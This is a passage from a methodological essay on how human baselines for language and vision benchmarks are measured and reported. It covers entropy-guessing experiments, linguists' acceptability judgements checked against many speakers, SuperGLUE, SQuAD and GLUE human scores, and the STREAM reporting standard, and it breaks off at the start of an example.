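Using one subject was reasonable for Shannon's purpose. His upper limit holds for any guesser, and a better guesser only lowers it, so one person's predictions are enough to show that English is at least that predictable. The lower limit is less secure, since Shannon proved it only for a perfect guesser and relied on rough calculations to extend it to a human one. Quoting 1.3 bits as human performance is a problem because it is one person's result.

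A hundred passages are also a small sample. Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 sessions from this data, the middle 90% of the estimates ran from 1.12 to 1.47 bits. Small samples also gave slightly low estimates on average, because they tend to miss the rare letters that take many guesses.

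Ren and colleagues estimated an upper limit of about 1.41 bits from all sessions and 1.22 from the thousand best. They prefer the lower figure because entropy depends on the best possible prediction. That argument is sound in principle, but a session is one person's attempt at one sentence, so the best thousand also include easy sentences, lucky guesses and possibly some cheating, since nobody could stop participants from searching for the sentence online. We therefore can't treat the drop from 1.41 to 1.22 as the difference between average and good guessers.

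### Cover and King's gamblers

Counting guesses throws away information about confidence. A first guess that the subject is sure of counts the same as a first guess that barely beat the second. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had their subjects bet instead. Each began with one unit of capital and divided all of it among the 27 symbols. The money on the correct symbol paid 27 times the stake, and the rest was lost. In the form that Debowski (2018) gives, if $S_n$ is the capital after $n$ letters, the estimate of entropy is

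$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n.$$

A subject who spreads the money evenly never wins or loses and gets 4.75 bits. The best strategy is to bet in proportion to the true probabilities, so the final capital shows how good the subject's probability estimates were.

Twelve people bet on the same 75 letters from the Jefferson biography. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, and Ren and colleagues both report individual results of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter. The 0.61-bit gap adds up over 75 letters, so the best gambler gave the actual text a probability about 60 trillion times as high as the worst gambler did.

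A weighted average of everyone's bets gave 1.25 bits, better than any individual. Averaging helps because a confident mistake causes a large loss, and averaging makes such mistakes less extreme. If one gambler puts 80% on the right letter the first time and 20% the second time, and another does the reverse, each loses an average of 1.32 bits per letter. The average of their bets puts 50% on the right letter both times and loses only 1 bit per letter. With equal weights, the combined bets are guaranteed to do at least as well as the average gambler, but beating the best one, as happened here, depends on people making different mistakes.

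Cover and King also had two people bet on a different book, and the two scored 1.26 and 1.30. Such a small gap doesn't show that people hardly differ at this task, because two random people would score that close together about one time in eight even if people differed as much as the original twelve.

The spread also affects how computers compare with humans. In 1996, Teahan and Cleary ran a text-compression program on Cover and King's passage, after training it on other writing by the same biographer. It needed 1.73 bits per letter, which was better than the worst of the twelve gamblers but far behind the best. Whether the program had passed human performance therefore depended on which gambler supplied the baseline.

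### People against language models at the models' own task

Language models train on a version of the same game, predicting the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on web text in two ways.

The first measure was top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens that the test-taker's best guess gets right. Sixty people from the researchers' lab and a Facebook group made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 56%, and even a model with only 125 million parameters beat all of the people.

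Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, and their accuracies ranged from 26% to 32%. With 500 guesses, chance produces a standard deviation of about 2 points, so seven equally able people would typically span about 5 points, only slightly less than the 6 observed. The players' true abilities could still differ by a point or two, but nothing suggests a spread like that among Cover and King's gamblers. Two earlier studies that Shlegeris and colleagues cite found similar accuracies on slightly different tasks. A group of 50 predicting a podcast transcript scored 28%, and eight people filling in missing words scored 26%.

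Some of the gap between people and models may come from the format. Models are trained on text already divided into tokens, while the players had to learn the divisions as they played. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of that was due to the format, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

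The second measure was perplexity, which accounts for confidence. If a test-taker gives the correct token a probability $h$, the loss on that token is $-\log_2 h$ bits. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the test-taker is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 people made comparisons instead. They saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one from a small language model, and chose one of eleven probabilities from 1% to 99% that the first was real. If $r(x,y)$ is how many times likelier a person thinks token $x$ is than the correct token $y$, the probability of the correct token is

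$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a small number of tokens that the model considered likely. By this method too, people did worse than small language models.

The calculation combines answers from different people and assumes that they all share one set of probabilities. It produces a single perplexity for a composite human, from which readers can't tell how much the 54 people differed.

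There is also a serious objection to treating that perplexity as a measure of how well people predict. It rises when people are badly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match how often they are right. Imagine someone who picks the right one of two tokens 80% of the time. If they always report 80% confidence, their average loss is 0.72 bits. If they always report 99%, it becomes

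$$-0.8\log_2 0.99 - 0.2\log_2 0.01 \approx 1.34 \text{ bits}.$$

That is worse than the 1 bit they would lose by answering 50% every time, although they are right just as often as before. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that poor calibration probably explains part of the high human perplexity, and some players found the scoring rules hard to understand. Having only eleven probabilities to choose from may also have hurt their scores. But the estimate tends to come out too low, because a small sample misses unlikely tokens that people wrongly think are plausible.

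Cover and King's results are open to the same objection, since a gambler who bets too much on unlikely letters loses capital even when the letter they bet most on is usually right. Part of the range from 1.29 to 1.90 may therefore reflect skill at betting. Top-1 accuracy doesn't require people to give probabilities, so it is better evidence that models beat people here. This may also be one reason the players on that task had such similar scores.

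### What goes with a small spread

The table collects the results, together with the six students who took the MATH test in the previous section.

| Task | People | Observed variation | After removing chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 6 | 40% to 90% | standard deviation of about 16 points |
| Noun phrases | 7 | 83.9 to 92.9 | about 3 points |
| Slovene hints | 57 | standard deviation of 6 points | about 3 points |
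| Next token, top-1 | 7 practised players | 26% to 32% | possibly close to zero |
| Fluency ratings | about 80 | median correlation 0.73, best 0.88 | mostly real |
| Betting on letters | 12 | 1.29 to 1.90 bits | unknown |

The last two rows use different units, so they can't be ranked against the others. Point differences in the first four rows aren't directly comparable either, because scores have less room to vary near 0% or 100%, and a 3-point difference is a larger share of a 29% score than of an 89% one.

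Shared native skill seems the most plausible explanation for a small spread. Every adult speaker has practised understanding hints and anticipating words for decades, whereas practice at competition mathematics varies widely. But the gamblers also had a lifetime of English, and they differed a lot. A language task can also require a skill that speakers don't share, such as handling probabilities or remembering the Treebank's rules for placing brackets.

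The evidence that clear instructions reduce differences between individuals is weaker than one might expect. The Slovene volunteers had no instructions beyond the questions and differed little, while the speaking raters had training and differed a great deal. Training may well have narrowed the differences between those raters, but only a comparison with untrained raters could show that. The Slovene questions were probably clear enough without further instructions, whereas each speaking rater had to decide what a fluency score of 6 out of 10 sounds like.

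That also suggests that unambiguous labels matter, since people can converge on a right answer only if there is one. The fluency ratings fit this idea, but the Manner questions fit it less well. Raters got only 68% of them right, which suggests that many were hard or debatable, yet the true spread in scores was probably only about 6 points. Raters who make the same mistakes can have similar scores, just as they can have high agreement.

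These six tasks can't establish a general rule because they differ in skill, instructions, labels and scoring all at once, any of which could explain a given spread. The participants were also more alike than the general public, since they were graduate students in one subject, volunteers who finished a questionnaire, or people around one research lab. A wider sample would probably vary more. A proper test would change one factor at a time with comparable people, or at least repeat one task with many samples, as linguists have done for judgements of whether sentences are acceptable.

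## Linguists' own judgements tested against many speakers

Most English speakers accept "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and reject "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?", although both are about what the picture showed and no school teaches the difference. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) use this pair in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* to illustrate the main kind of evidence in syntax, the study of how words combine into sentences. A theory of English syntax has to allow the first question and rule out the second.

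Since the 1950s, syntacticians have mostly relied on their own judgements of which sentences are acceptable. A syntactician makes up a sentence, judges it, perhaps asks a few colleagues, and prints an asterisk in front of it if it sounds unacceptable. The asterisk is a claim about speakers of the language in general, even if only one speaker has judged the sentence. Researchers have since tested hundreds of these claims with large groups of speakers, and the results are probably the best evidence available on whether one author's judgement can represent a population's.

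### One judge and one example

Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, objected that a typical judgement comes from one person considering one sentence or pair of sentences. Both $P$ and $N$ in the variance formula are then 1, so averaging reduces neither the person term nor the item term. With a single pair, a difference might also come from the particular words rather than the structure. Clark made the same point about nouns and verbs.

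Their main worry was bias. When a linguist needs a sentence to be unacceptable and a colleague finds it fine, the linguist may dismiss the colleague's judgement as belonging to another dialect. Anyone who knows the theory may use it to decide a difficult case, and colleagues may sense which answer the author wants. Asking more colleagues doesn't help much if they all share the same bias, just as adding co-authors to a human baseline doesn't remove $\beta$.

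One of their examples concerns questions with several question words. Syntacticians had reported that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?", and several theories relied on this difference, but experiments with many speakers didn't find it. Another questionable judgement they cite comes from Gibson's own doctoral thesis. In a longer paper, *The need for quantitative methods in syntax and semantics research* (2010), they added that a judgement can depend on which sentences the linguist has just been thinking about.

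In a reply to Gibson and Fedorenko, the linguists Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff accepted that judgements can be biased but compared many of them to optical illusions, which a reader can confirm at a glance. They argued that requiring an experiment for every judgement would cripple research on languages whose speakers are hard to reach. They also thought that the experiment on question words should have included, as a control, phrases such as "what who carried last week". They relied on their own judgement that such phrases were worse than "what who carried when".

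Measuring how often linguists' judgements are right requires a complete or random sample of those judgements, because a few correct or incorrect examples can't show the overall rate.

### Testing a textbook and a journal

Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, tested all 469 relevant examples from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax* on 440 people who didn't know the theories involved. Some gave yes-or-no judgements, and others did magnitude estimation, rating a sentence's acceptability as a multiple of a reference sentence's. At most 2% of the results disagreed with the textbook.

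Textbook examples are an easy test, since an author can choose the clearest ones. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, therefore sampled examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal. They estimated that its articles from 2001 to 2010 contained about 1,743 suitable English examples. They randomly drew 150 of these that linguists had marked as unacceptable or doubtful in the articles. They matched each with a similar acceptable sentence, taken from the article in 119 cases and constructed from its discussion in the other 31. They then wrote more pairs with the same structure, bringing the total to eight per contrast, so that the result wouldn't depend on the words of one example.

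One contrast turned out to be a duplicate, which left 149 (the journal version has 148). The researchers recruited 936 people on Mechanical Turk, 312 for each of three tasks, and analysed every task in five ways.

| Task | What the speaker does | Contrasts that agree with the linguists, depending on the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | Rates each sentence against a reference sentence | 85–99% |
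| Seven-point scale | Rates each sentence from 1 to 7 | 87–97% |
| Forced choice | Picks the better sentence of a pair | 94–97% |

The highest figures count any difference in the right direction, while the lower ones count only statistically significant differences. Sprouse and colleagues prefer the forced-choice task because it is the most sensitive. They pair it with an analysis that treats both speakers and sentences as samples, as Clark recommended. By that measure, 141 of the 149 contrasts (95%) held, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 90% to 97%.

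About a hundred people judged each contrast, so a split of roughly 60 to 40 was enough to count as agreement with the linguist. The 95% figure therefore doesn't mean that 95% of speakers agreed. In benchmark terms, the linguists' judgements predicted a group vote well.

In *SNAP Judgments*, Mahowald, Graff and colleagues tested 100 more contrasts from the same journal and measured how large the differences were. In their rating experiment, the average difference was in the predicted direction for all 100. But 19 of the differences were small (less than half a standard deviation), and 7 of those were less than a fifth of a standard deviation. An asterisk doesn't show whether nearly everyone hears the difference or it appears only in the average of a large group.

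Mahowald and colleagues also disagreed with Sprouse and colleagues about whether an error rate of 5% is low. Sprouse and colleagues had pointed out that psychologists tolerate a 5% risk of a false positive. Mahowald and colleagues replied that this is the most a psychologist will accept for a single result, and that many results have a much lower risk and are reported with numbers that show it. The average paper in the journal sample has 33 English examples, so at 5% it would contain one or two wrong judgements, and readers couldn't tell which. That seems right to me for any one paper's argument, though a theory that rests on hundreds of examples can still hold if a few are wrong.

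Their remedy is a small survey in which a linguist asks seven people about seven different sentence pairs. If all seven prefer the expected sentence, a full experiment would probably show at least 75% agreement. All seven would give the expected answer less than 1% of the time if speakers were evenly split, 13% of the time if three quarters of speakers shared the preference, and 70% of the time if 95% did. A single speaker would give it 50%, 75% and 95% of the time, so one person's answer distinguishes these cases much less well.

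### When linguists and speakers disagree

For two of the eight failed contrasts, speakers in all three tasks preferred the sentence that the linguist had marked as unacceptable. One article had marked "There is likely a man to appear" as unacceptable and "There is likely to appear a man" as fine, but speakers preferred the first. Sprouse and colleagues stress that this doesn't show who is right about the grammar, because linguists may be biased and untrained speakers may misread an unusual sentence. A human baseline only needs the author's judgements to represent the population's, and in these two cases they didn't.

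The other reversed judgement came from a paper by Colin Phillips, a prominent defender of the traditional method. Phillips noted that the speakers' verdict could help the paper's main analysis, because the original judgement had complicated it. Bias towards his own theory is therefore unlikely to explain the error.

The 95% figure probably overstates how reliable a lone author's judgements are, for two reasons. First, colleagues and reviewers have often had a chance to object to a judgement before a journal publishes it. In the experience of Sprouse and colleagues, linguists also consult more people than their critics assume, although papers rarely record this. Second, authors choose which sentences to print and can leave out the ones they aren't sure about, whereas a benchmark annotator has to answer every item.

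### Obvious contrasts and contested ones

Adger's textbook includes the ungrammatical "The bear snuffleds" to show that English past-tense verbs don't take an extra ending. *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages* (Linzen and Oseki, 2018) points out that nobody doubts such examples, and that they are common in journals too. For instance, the *Linguistic Inquiry* sample contains "Each other like Wallace and Greg". A random sample therefore mixes judgements that other speakers are almost certain to confirm with the subtle ones that critics worry about.

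Eight of the 149 contrasts failed, a rate of 5.4%, but the rate among the less obvious ones depends on how many were too obvious to fail. If 70% were, the rate among the rest was 18%, and if 90% were, it was 54%.

Linzen and Oseki, native speakers of Hebrew and Japanese respectively, picked 14 published contrasts in each language that they found questionable and four that were uncontroversial. Volunteers recruited through Facebook, 76 for Hebrew and 98 for Japanese, rated the sentences from 1 to 7.

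| Language | Questionable contrasts that failed | Uncontroversial contrasts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 7 of 14 | 0 of 4 |
| Japanese | 4 of 14 | 0 of 4 |

In one Hebrew contrast that speakers' ratings did not confirm, a linguist had marked the equivalent of "Dan handed the envelope" as unacceptable because it leaves out the recipient. Speakers gave it an average of 6.7 out of 7, against 6.9 for the version with a recipient. In two other Hebrew contrasts, speakers significantly preferred the sentence that had been marked unacceptable.

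Some of the failures may reflect real differences that the experiment missed, since it could reliably detect only gaps of about half a point or more. Linzen and Oseki also considered whether opposite ratings from speakers of two dialects might have cancelled out, but the ratings showed no sign of two distinct groups.

They suspect that judgements in smaller languages are less reliable because fewer reviewers are native speakers. Their comparisons with English gave mixed results. Of 13 English sentences that the original authors had marked with a question mark, only one belonged to a contrast that failed. But among the 20 English contrasts with the weakest effects, 11 failed on the seven-point scale. The second comparison is less informative than it looks because it selects contrasts that were weak in the experiment, which makes failures likely.

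The failure rates of 50% and 29% apply to the contrasts that Linzen and Oseki doubted, not to Hebrew and Japanese linguistics as a whole. They estimate that there were dozens of unproblematic contrasts for every questionable one, and they reject any talk of a replication crisis. Even so, a second linguist's doubts help identify bad judgements. Eleven of the 28 contrasts they doubted failed, compared with none of the eight they considered obvious. They didn't test the subtle judgements they believed, so the number of bad ones they overlooked is unknown.

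### CoLA, where the author's judgement is the label

Warstadt and colleagues turned published judgements into a benchmark, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). It contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 books and articles, including 948 from Adger's textbook. The test-taker sees one sentence and decides whether it is acceptable. The reference label is the original author's judgement wherever possible, so a human score on CoLA measures how well other people reproduce individual linguists' judgements.

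About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, and a test-taker who accepted everything would be right 70% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and about 0 for answers unrelated to them. If the test-taker accepts the same share $q$ of sentences as the labels do and gets a share $e$ of all sentences wrong, the correlation is

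$$1 - \frac{e}{2q(1-q)}.$$

With $q = 0.7$, each extra percentage point of errors lowers the correlation by about 0.024.

Five doctoral students in linguistics, all native speakers, judged 200 of the CoLA sentences. Nangia and Bowman (2019) later gave 500 to crowd workers for *Human vs. Muppet*, a study of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Leaderboards list their result, 66.4, as human performance on CoLA. That figure is the score for the majority vote of five workers, not for one person.

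| Judges | Matthews correlation × 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students, average | 69.7 | 86.1% |
| Doctoral students, vote of five | 71.3 | 87% |
| Crowd workers, vote of five | 66.4 | about 86%, by the formula above |
| Crowd workers, only sentences on which all five agreed | 83.6 | not reported |
| Best model in May 2019 | 65.4 | not reported |

Nangia and Bowman attribute the gap of 4.9 between the two votes to the students' expertise, which may explain part of it. But the gap corresponds to only one or two points of accuracy, and the two groups judged different sentences. With samples of 200 and 500, chance alone could produce a gap this large.

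Majority voting barely improved the students' accuracy. Five people who were each right 86% of the time and made independent errors would score about 98% by majority, but when these students disagreed with the labels, they mostly did so on the same sentences. Individually, they matched their majority 93% of the time, although that majority included their own votes. Warstadt and colleagues attributed one or two percentage points of the disagreement to errors in scanning the sources, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect between the students and the original authors. A model that judged every sentence as the students' majority did would score only 87%.

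That is well below the 95% from *Linguistic Inquiry*. One likely reason is that CoLA shows sentences one at a time, and linguists can agree about which of two sentences is better but still draw the line between good and bad in different places. Sprouse and colleagues similarly looked for the one cut-off on the rating scale that best separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences in their own data, and nearly 10% still fell on the wrong side.

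CoLA also mixes obvious sentences, such as "They can sing", with ones that specialists argue about, so its human score depends on the mixture, as the replication rates do. *JCoLA*, a Japanese counterpart (Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2023), separates the relatively simple judgements in textbooks and handbooks from those in journal articles. Separate scores for the two sets are easier to interpret than a combined score.

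### Comparing sentences and scoring people

One linguist can do so well on pairs because the person effect applies to both sentences and cancels out. A strict judge marks both sentences down and a lenient one marks both up, but they can still agree about which is better. One author can show which of two versions of a benchmark is harder for the same reason. The comparison still reflects each person's particular reactions to the sentences, as well as the real difference between them. Those reactions seem fairly stable, since *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (2018) reports high reliability both between people and within individuals.

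The person effect doesn't cancel out in a single-annotator baseline. An author could be excellent at judging which of two test questions is harder and still score far from the average.

Acceptability is also unusual because the speakers of a language collectively decide what is acceptable in it, so a linguist who disagrees with nearly all of them about an ordinary sentence is wrong about how they speak. In translation and mathematics, the right answer doesn't depend on how many people give it. A translator may be right about what a foreign sentence means even if most people, who don't know the language, disagree. The six students who took the MATH test scored anywhere from 40% to 90%. High agreement about acceptability is therefore no reason to expect one person's score in translation or mathematics to be close to anyone else's.

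## How single-annotator baselines are reported and how they should be

How much people differ depends on the task, so readers can't interpret one person's score without knowing who that person was and what they had to do. Papers often leave out this information, even when many people contributed to the human score.

### The human scores in SuperGLUE and SQuAD

SuperGLUE's leaderboard compares models with a single row of human scores. Declerck and colleagues traced the ten scores to five studies that differed in how many people they used, what share of the test items they covered, how they combined answers and how much they paid. The table lists each human score beside the best score among the leaderboard's top five models at the time.

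| Task | Annotators | Test items | Method of combining | Hourly pay | Human score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in Context | 4 | 300 of 1,400 | average | not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Multi-sentence reading (MultiRC) | 4 native speakers | all 166 | majority vote | not given | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 5 per item | 500 of 3,000 | majority vote | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Commonsense reading (ReCoRD) | 2,257 in total | not given | not given | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
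| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and five other tasks | 5 per item | 100 per task | majority vote | $23.75 | 89.0 on BoolQ | 92.4 on BoolQ |

Models beat the human score on six of the ten tasks. For Declerck and colleagues, the most glaring problem is that people answered a small subset of the test items while models answered all of them. A random subset doesn't favour either side, but it makes the human score imprecise. On BoolQ, people got 89 of 100 items right, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 81% to 94%, and the scores of all five leading models fall inside it. On RTE, people answered 500 items, which narrows the interval to about 91% to 95%, and only the best model scores above it.

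Annotator screening is harder to correct for. For BoolQ and the five tasks in the same study, crowd workers practised on 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test. The human score therefore comes from a vote among the better half of the workers. If workers' true accuracies had the 5-point standard deviation of the invented benchmark, and the practice round sorted them perfectly, the better half would average 4 points more than the whole group, even before the vote.

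Declerck and colleagues also suspect that low pay hurt the human scores on ReCoRD and perhaps MultiRC. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving similar people the same task at different pay rates, and faulty labels could explain a low score equally well. In one MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labeled correct and "The object's mass" is labeled wrong.

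In SQuAD1.1, at least three workers answered each question by marking the shortest piece of a paragraph that contained the answer. The instructions suggested two minutes for five questions. The human score comes from checking one answer to each question against the others. Different questions had different workers, so the score is closer to an average over the pool than to one annotator's score, as is also true of the "single annotator" in Natural Questions.

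Comparing one worker's answer with two others penalises people for reasonable differences. Suppose that 60% of workers would mark "Santa Clara" as the answer and 40% would mark "Santa Clara, California". A random worker's answer matches at least one of two other workers' answers with probability

$$0.6\,(1-0.4^2) + 0.4\,(1-0.6^2) = 0.76.$$

Nobody in this example has misread anything, and a model that always gives the more popular version matches 84% of the time. If the model's answer could match any of the three workers' answers, rather than only the two left over for the human comparison, it would match 94% of the time.

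The best systems beat the human score by 8.3 points in exact matches on SQuAD1.1 and by 4.1 points on its successor, SQuAD2.0. For SQuAD2.0, the researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote. This change of method may explain part of the smaller lead, but SQuAD2.0 also added questions that have no answer, so the two leads aren't directly comparable.

### What vision benchmarks leave out

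In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers behind 101 benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used a language model to help find the relevant passages and checked every entry by hand.

| What the paper gives | Papers |
|---|---|
| No human evaluation | 52 |
| A human score, but not the number of people | 28 |
| A human score and the number of people | 21 |

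Only one paper stated a time limit for its human annotators, and only one gave the screen resolution. Twenty-eight papers don't give the number of annotators, so their human scores could come from one author or a hundred outside annotators. Kang and colleagues stress that these are gaps in documentation and that the studies themselves may have been careful.

To find out how much the missing details matter, the study tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. In the main experiment, every question had two options. People averaged 66.9% when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. They averaged 81.0% when they read the question first and could look at the image without a time limit. Thirteen of 20 models scored above 66.9%, and six scored above 81.0%.

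Much of that 14-point range comes from the 80-millisecond glimpse, which no author would use to set a baseline. A more realistic comparison is between the two conditions without a time limit, where reading the question before seeing the image raised accuracy from 75.8% to 81.0%. The number of options had a bigger effect. Restoring the original set of up to five options lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 points, depending on the viewing condition.

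Three of the ten benchmarks had a published human score. For Winoground, a test of matching captions to images, the published 89.5% is within two points of what people scored in the easiest condition. For V\*, which asks about small details in large images, the published score is 98.95%, but people in the easiest condition scored only 60.6%, where guessing would score 50%. They saw each image at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in, which probably explains most of the difference. V\* is the only benchmark whose paper reports the screen resolution, which gives readers some idea of the viewing conditions.

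Kang and colleagues add that the published scores were only meant to show that people could solve the tasks. A score of 98.95% is fine for that purpose, and one person with a good screen would be enough to establish it.

### How often authors are the annotators

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) surveyed 1,603 papers from the main conferences and journals in language research. The papers contain 2,667 annotation tasks, including building datasets, rating model outputs and measuring human performance. The papers' own authors did the annotation in 6.7% of the tasks from 2018 to 2021 and in 10.5% of those from 2022 to 2025.

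The increase may partly reflect better disclosure. Over the same period, the share of tasks with no information about who the annotators were fell from 13.1% to 8.3%. Some authors in the earlier period may have annotated the data themselves without reporting it. The survey also suggests that author annotation remains underreported, especially in studies where people rate model output.

The figures are rough, because a language model extracted them from the papers. On a hand-checked sample, its answer about who had annotated matched the researchers' final decision 59% of the time. Two human readers agreed 66% of the time, so the papers must often be unclear. Only about 300 of the tasks measured human performance, and the survey doesn't break these down by type of annotator, so we can't tell from it how common author baselines are.

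Papers describe the size of an annotation project more often than its quality. They gave the number of items for about 86% of tasks, but the annotators' language proficiency for only 24%, and they mentioned training for only 19%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues score each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reports. They reasonably treat agreement between annotators as inapplicable when there was only one, but this means a single-annotator study can get a perfect score without any evidence of how much people differ.

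Critics of evaluation have written little about reporting. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers about evaluation methods published between 1981 and 2024. Only 24 dealt with reporting, fewer than dealt with data, metrics or the design of comparisons.

### GLUE's "conservative estimate"

The GLUE study by Nangia and Bowman shows that a paper can describe its human baseline in detail in a few pages. For each of the nine tasks, crowd workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples, whose answers they could reveal. Only those who got at least 65% right could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items (145 for the smallest task), and the majority vote counted as the human answer. The paper gives the pay for both stages, and the researchers put the instructions online.

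Averaged over the nine tasks, humans scored 87.1, against 83.9 for the best model of the time and 80.5 for BERT. The paper's subtitle is "A Conservative Estimate of Human Performance", because people with more training would probably do better. That description is reasonable if "human performance" means the performance of well-trained people. But a vote of five workers usually beats a single worker, so 87.1 is probably too high an estimate for one briefly trained worker.

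Nangia and Bowman also reported scores for the items on which all five workers agreed, to find out whether unclear instructions had lowered people's scores.

| | All sampled items | Items on which all five workers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 87.1 | 93.7 |
| BERT | 80.5 | 83.5 |

The human lead over BERT grows from 6.6 to 10.2 points, partly because the researchers kept only questions on which people agree. This removes many questions that people find hard, as HellaSwag's screening does.

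If five workers were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and made independent mistakes, their unanimous answers would be right 99.9% of the time. On the GLUE task that asks whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, unanimous answers matched the labels only 89.4% of the time, a gap that careless workers can't explain. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the original guidelines and found it hard to write short instructions that fitted the labels. BERT, which had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, scored 92.5% on the same items.

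A lone author who scored 80% on the Quora task couldn't have told their own mistakes from faulty labels. They could at best describe the instructions and practice in as much detail as Nangia and Bowman did, so that readers could judge whether the score reflects understanding or familiarity with the labels.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

AI companies publish reports on the safety tests of their new models, and these reports often compare a model with human experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what such reports should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Three of the standard's 28 criteria concern human baselines. A report that meets only the minimum for a criterion earns half a point for it.

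| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number of participants and their qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias, such as taking everyone from one research group |
| Scores | A summary statistic, such as the mean | A measure of uncertainty, a reason for choosing the statistic, and any differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | How the researchers motivated participants, how long a typical question took, and any problems |

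All of this has to appear in the model report itself, even if someone else measured the human score and described it elsewhere. This rule is useful because people tend to copy scores without their context. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison.

STREAM grades how well a report describes its baseline and leaves readers to judge how strong the baseline is, so a report whose baseline is one fully described expert could earn all three points. The standard also doesn't specify what the measure of uncertainty should cover. In its example text, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 72.3%, but a reader can't tell whether that interval accounts for the choice of experts, the choice of questions, or both. This matters little with 15 people, but with one person the interval can only account for the choice of questions, and the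 baseline will seem more certain than it is if the report doesn't mention this.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The o3 report met, at least partly, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented benchmark in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Because Reed and colleagues had all helped write the standard, they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before settling the grades.

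All three reports include a version of the same virology test on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The Claude and o3 reports give human expert scores without labelled confidence intervals, while the Gemini report gives the intervals but no human scores. Readers therefore cannot check from any of the reports whether the difference between model and experts is larger than chance would produce.

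Reed and colleagues filled the gap for Gemini with published expert scores. The model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and close to them on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to pick every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. Scores for o3 suggest how much this matters. It scored 59% when it had to pick one correct option and 44% when it had to pick them all, though on slightly different sets of questions. Reed and colleagues point out the mismatch in a caption, so anyone who copied only the numbers would miss it.

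### A reporting list for one annotator

STREAM's criteria suit hired experts who see the questions for the first time. Authors who take their own test have more to disclose, especially their part in making it. The following list draws on both STREAM and the problems described in earlier sections.

| What to state | Why it matters when there is one annotator |
|---|---|
| Who: education, languages, relevant skills | Readers can decide whose performance the score might resemble |
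| Relation to the dataset: wrote the questions, wrote the labels, or neither | An annotator who wrote the labels will tend to agree with them, right or wrong |
| Prior exposure: items seen before, knowledge of traps or of how often each label occurs | This usually raises the score, and nobody else can estimate by how much |
| Training: practice items, and whether they came with answers | Practice teaches the benchmark's conventions as well as the task |
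| Time: any limit, the time actually spent, the number of sittings | Unlimited time raises a score, and fatigue lowers it |
| Tools: search engines, dictionaries, AI systems, and whether the model had them too | The comparison may be between people with different tools, not between person and model |
| Items: how many, how chosen, and the model's score on the same ones | A paired comparison is more precise |
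| Interval, and what it covers | With one person it covers the choice of items and never the choice of person |
| Quantity claimed | Usually that the task is feasible |
| Claims the score doesn't support | Usually average competence and any kind of ceiling |

Most of these can be reported in a few words. Prior exposure needs more detail because it comes in degrees. An author may have written the questions last week, read them a year ago, or only designed the program that generated them. "The annotator had not seen the test items" could be true of someone who had read thousands of training items made in the same way.

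The last two rows probably matter most, because they stop readers from choosing the most impressive interpretation and make authors decide what they wanted the score for. An author who only wanted to show that the questions make sense can say so, and then doesn't have to defend the score as an estimate of anything else.

SWAG's results table gives its author baseline as "Expert" with a score of 85.0. A fuller version could read:

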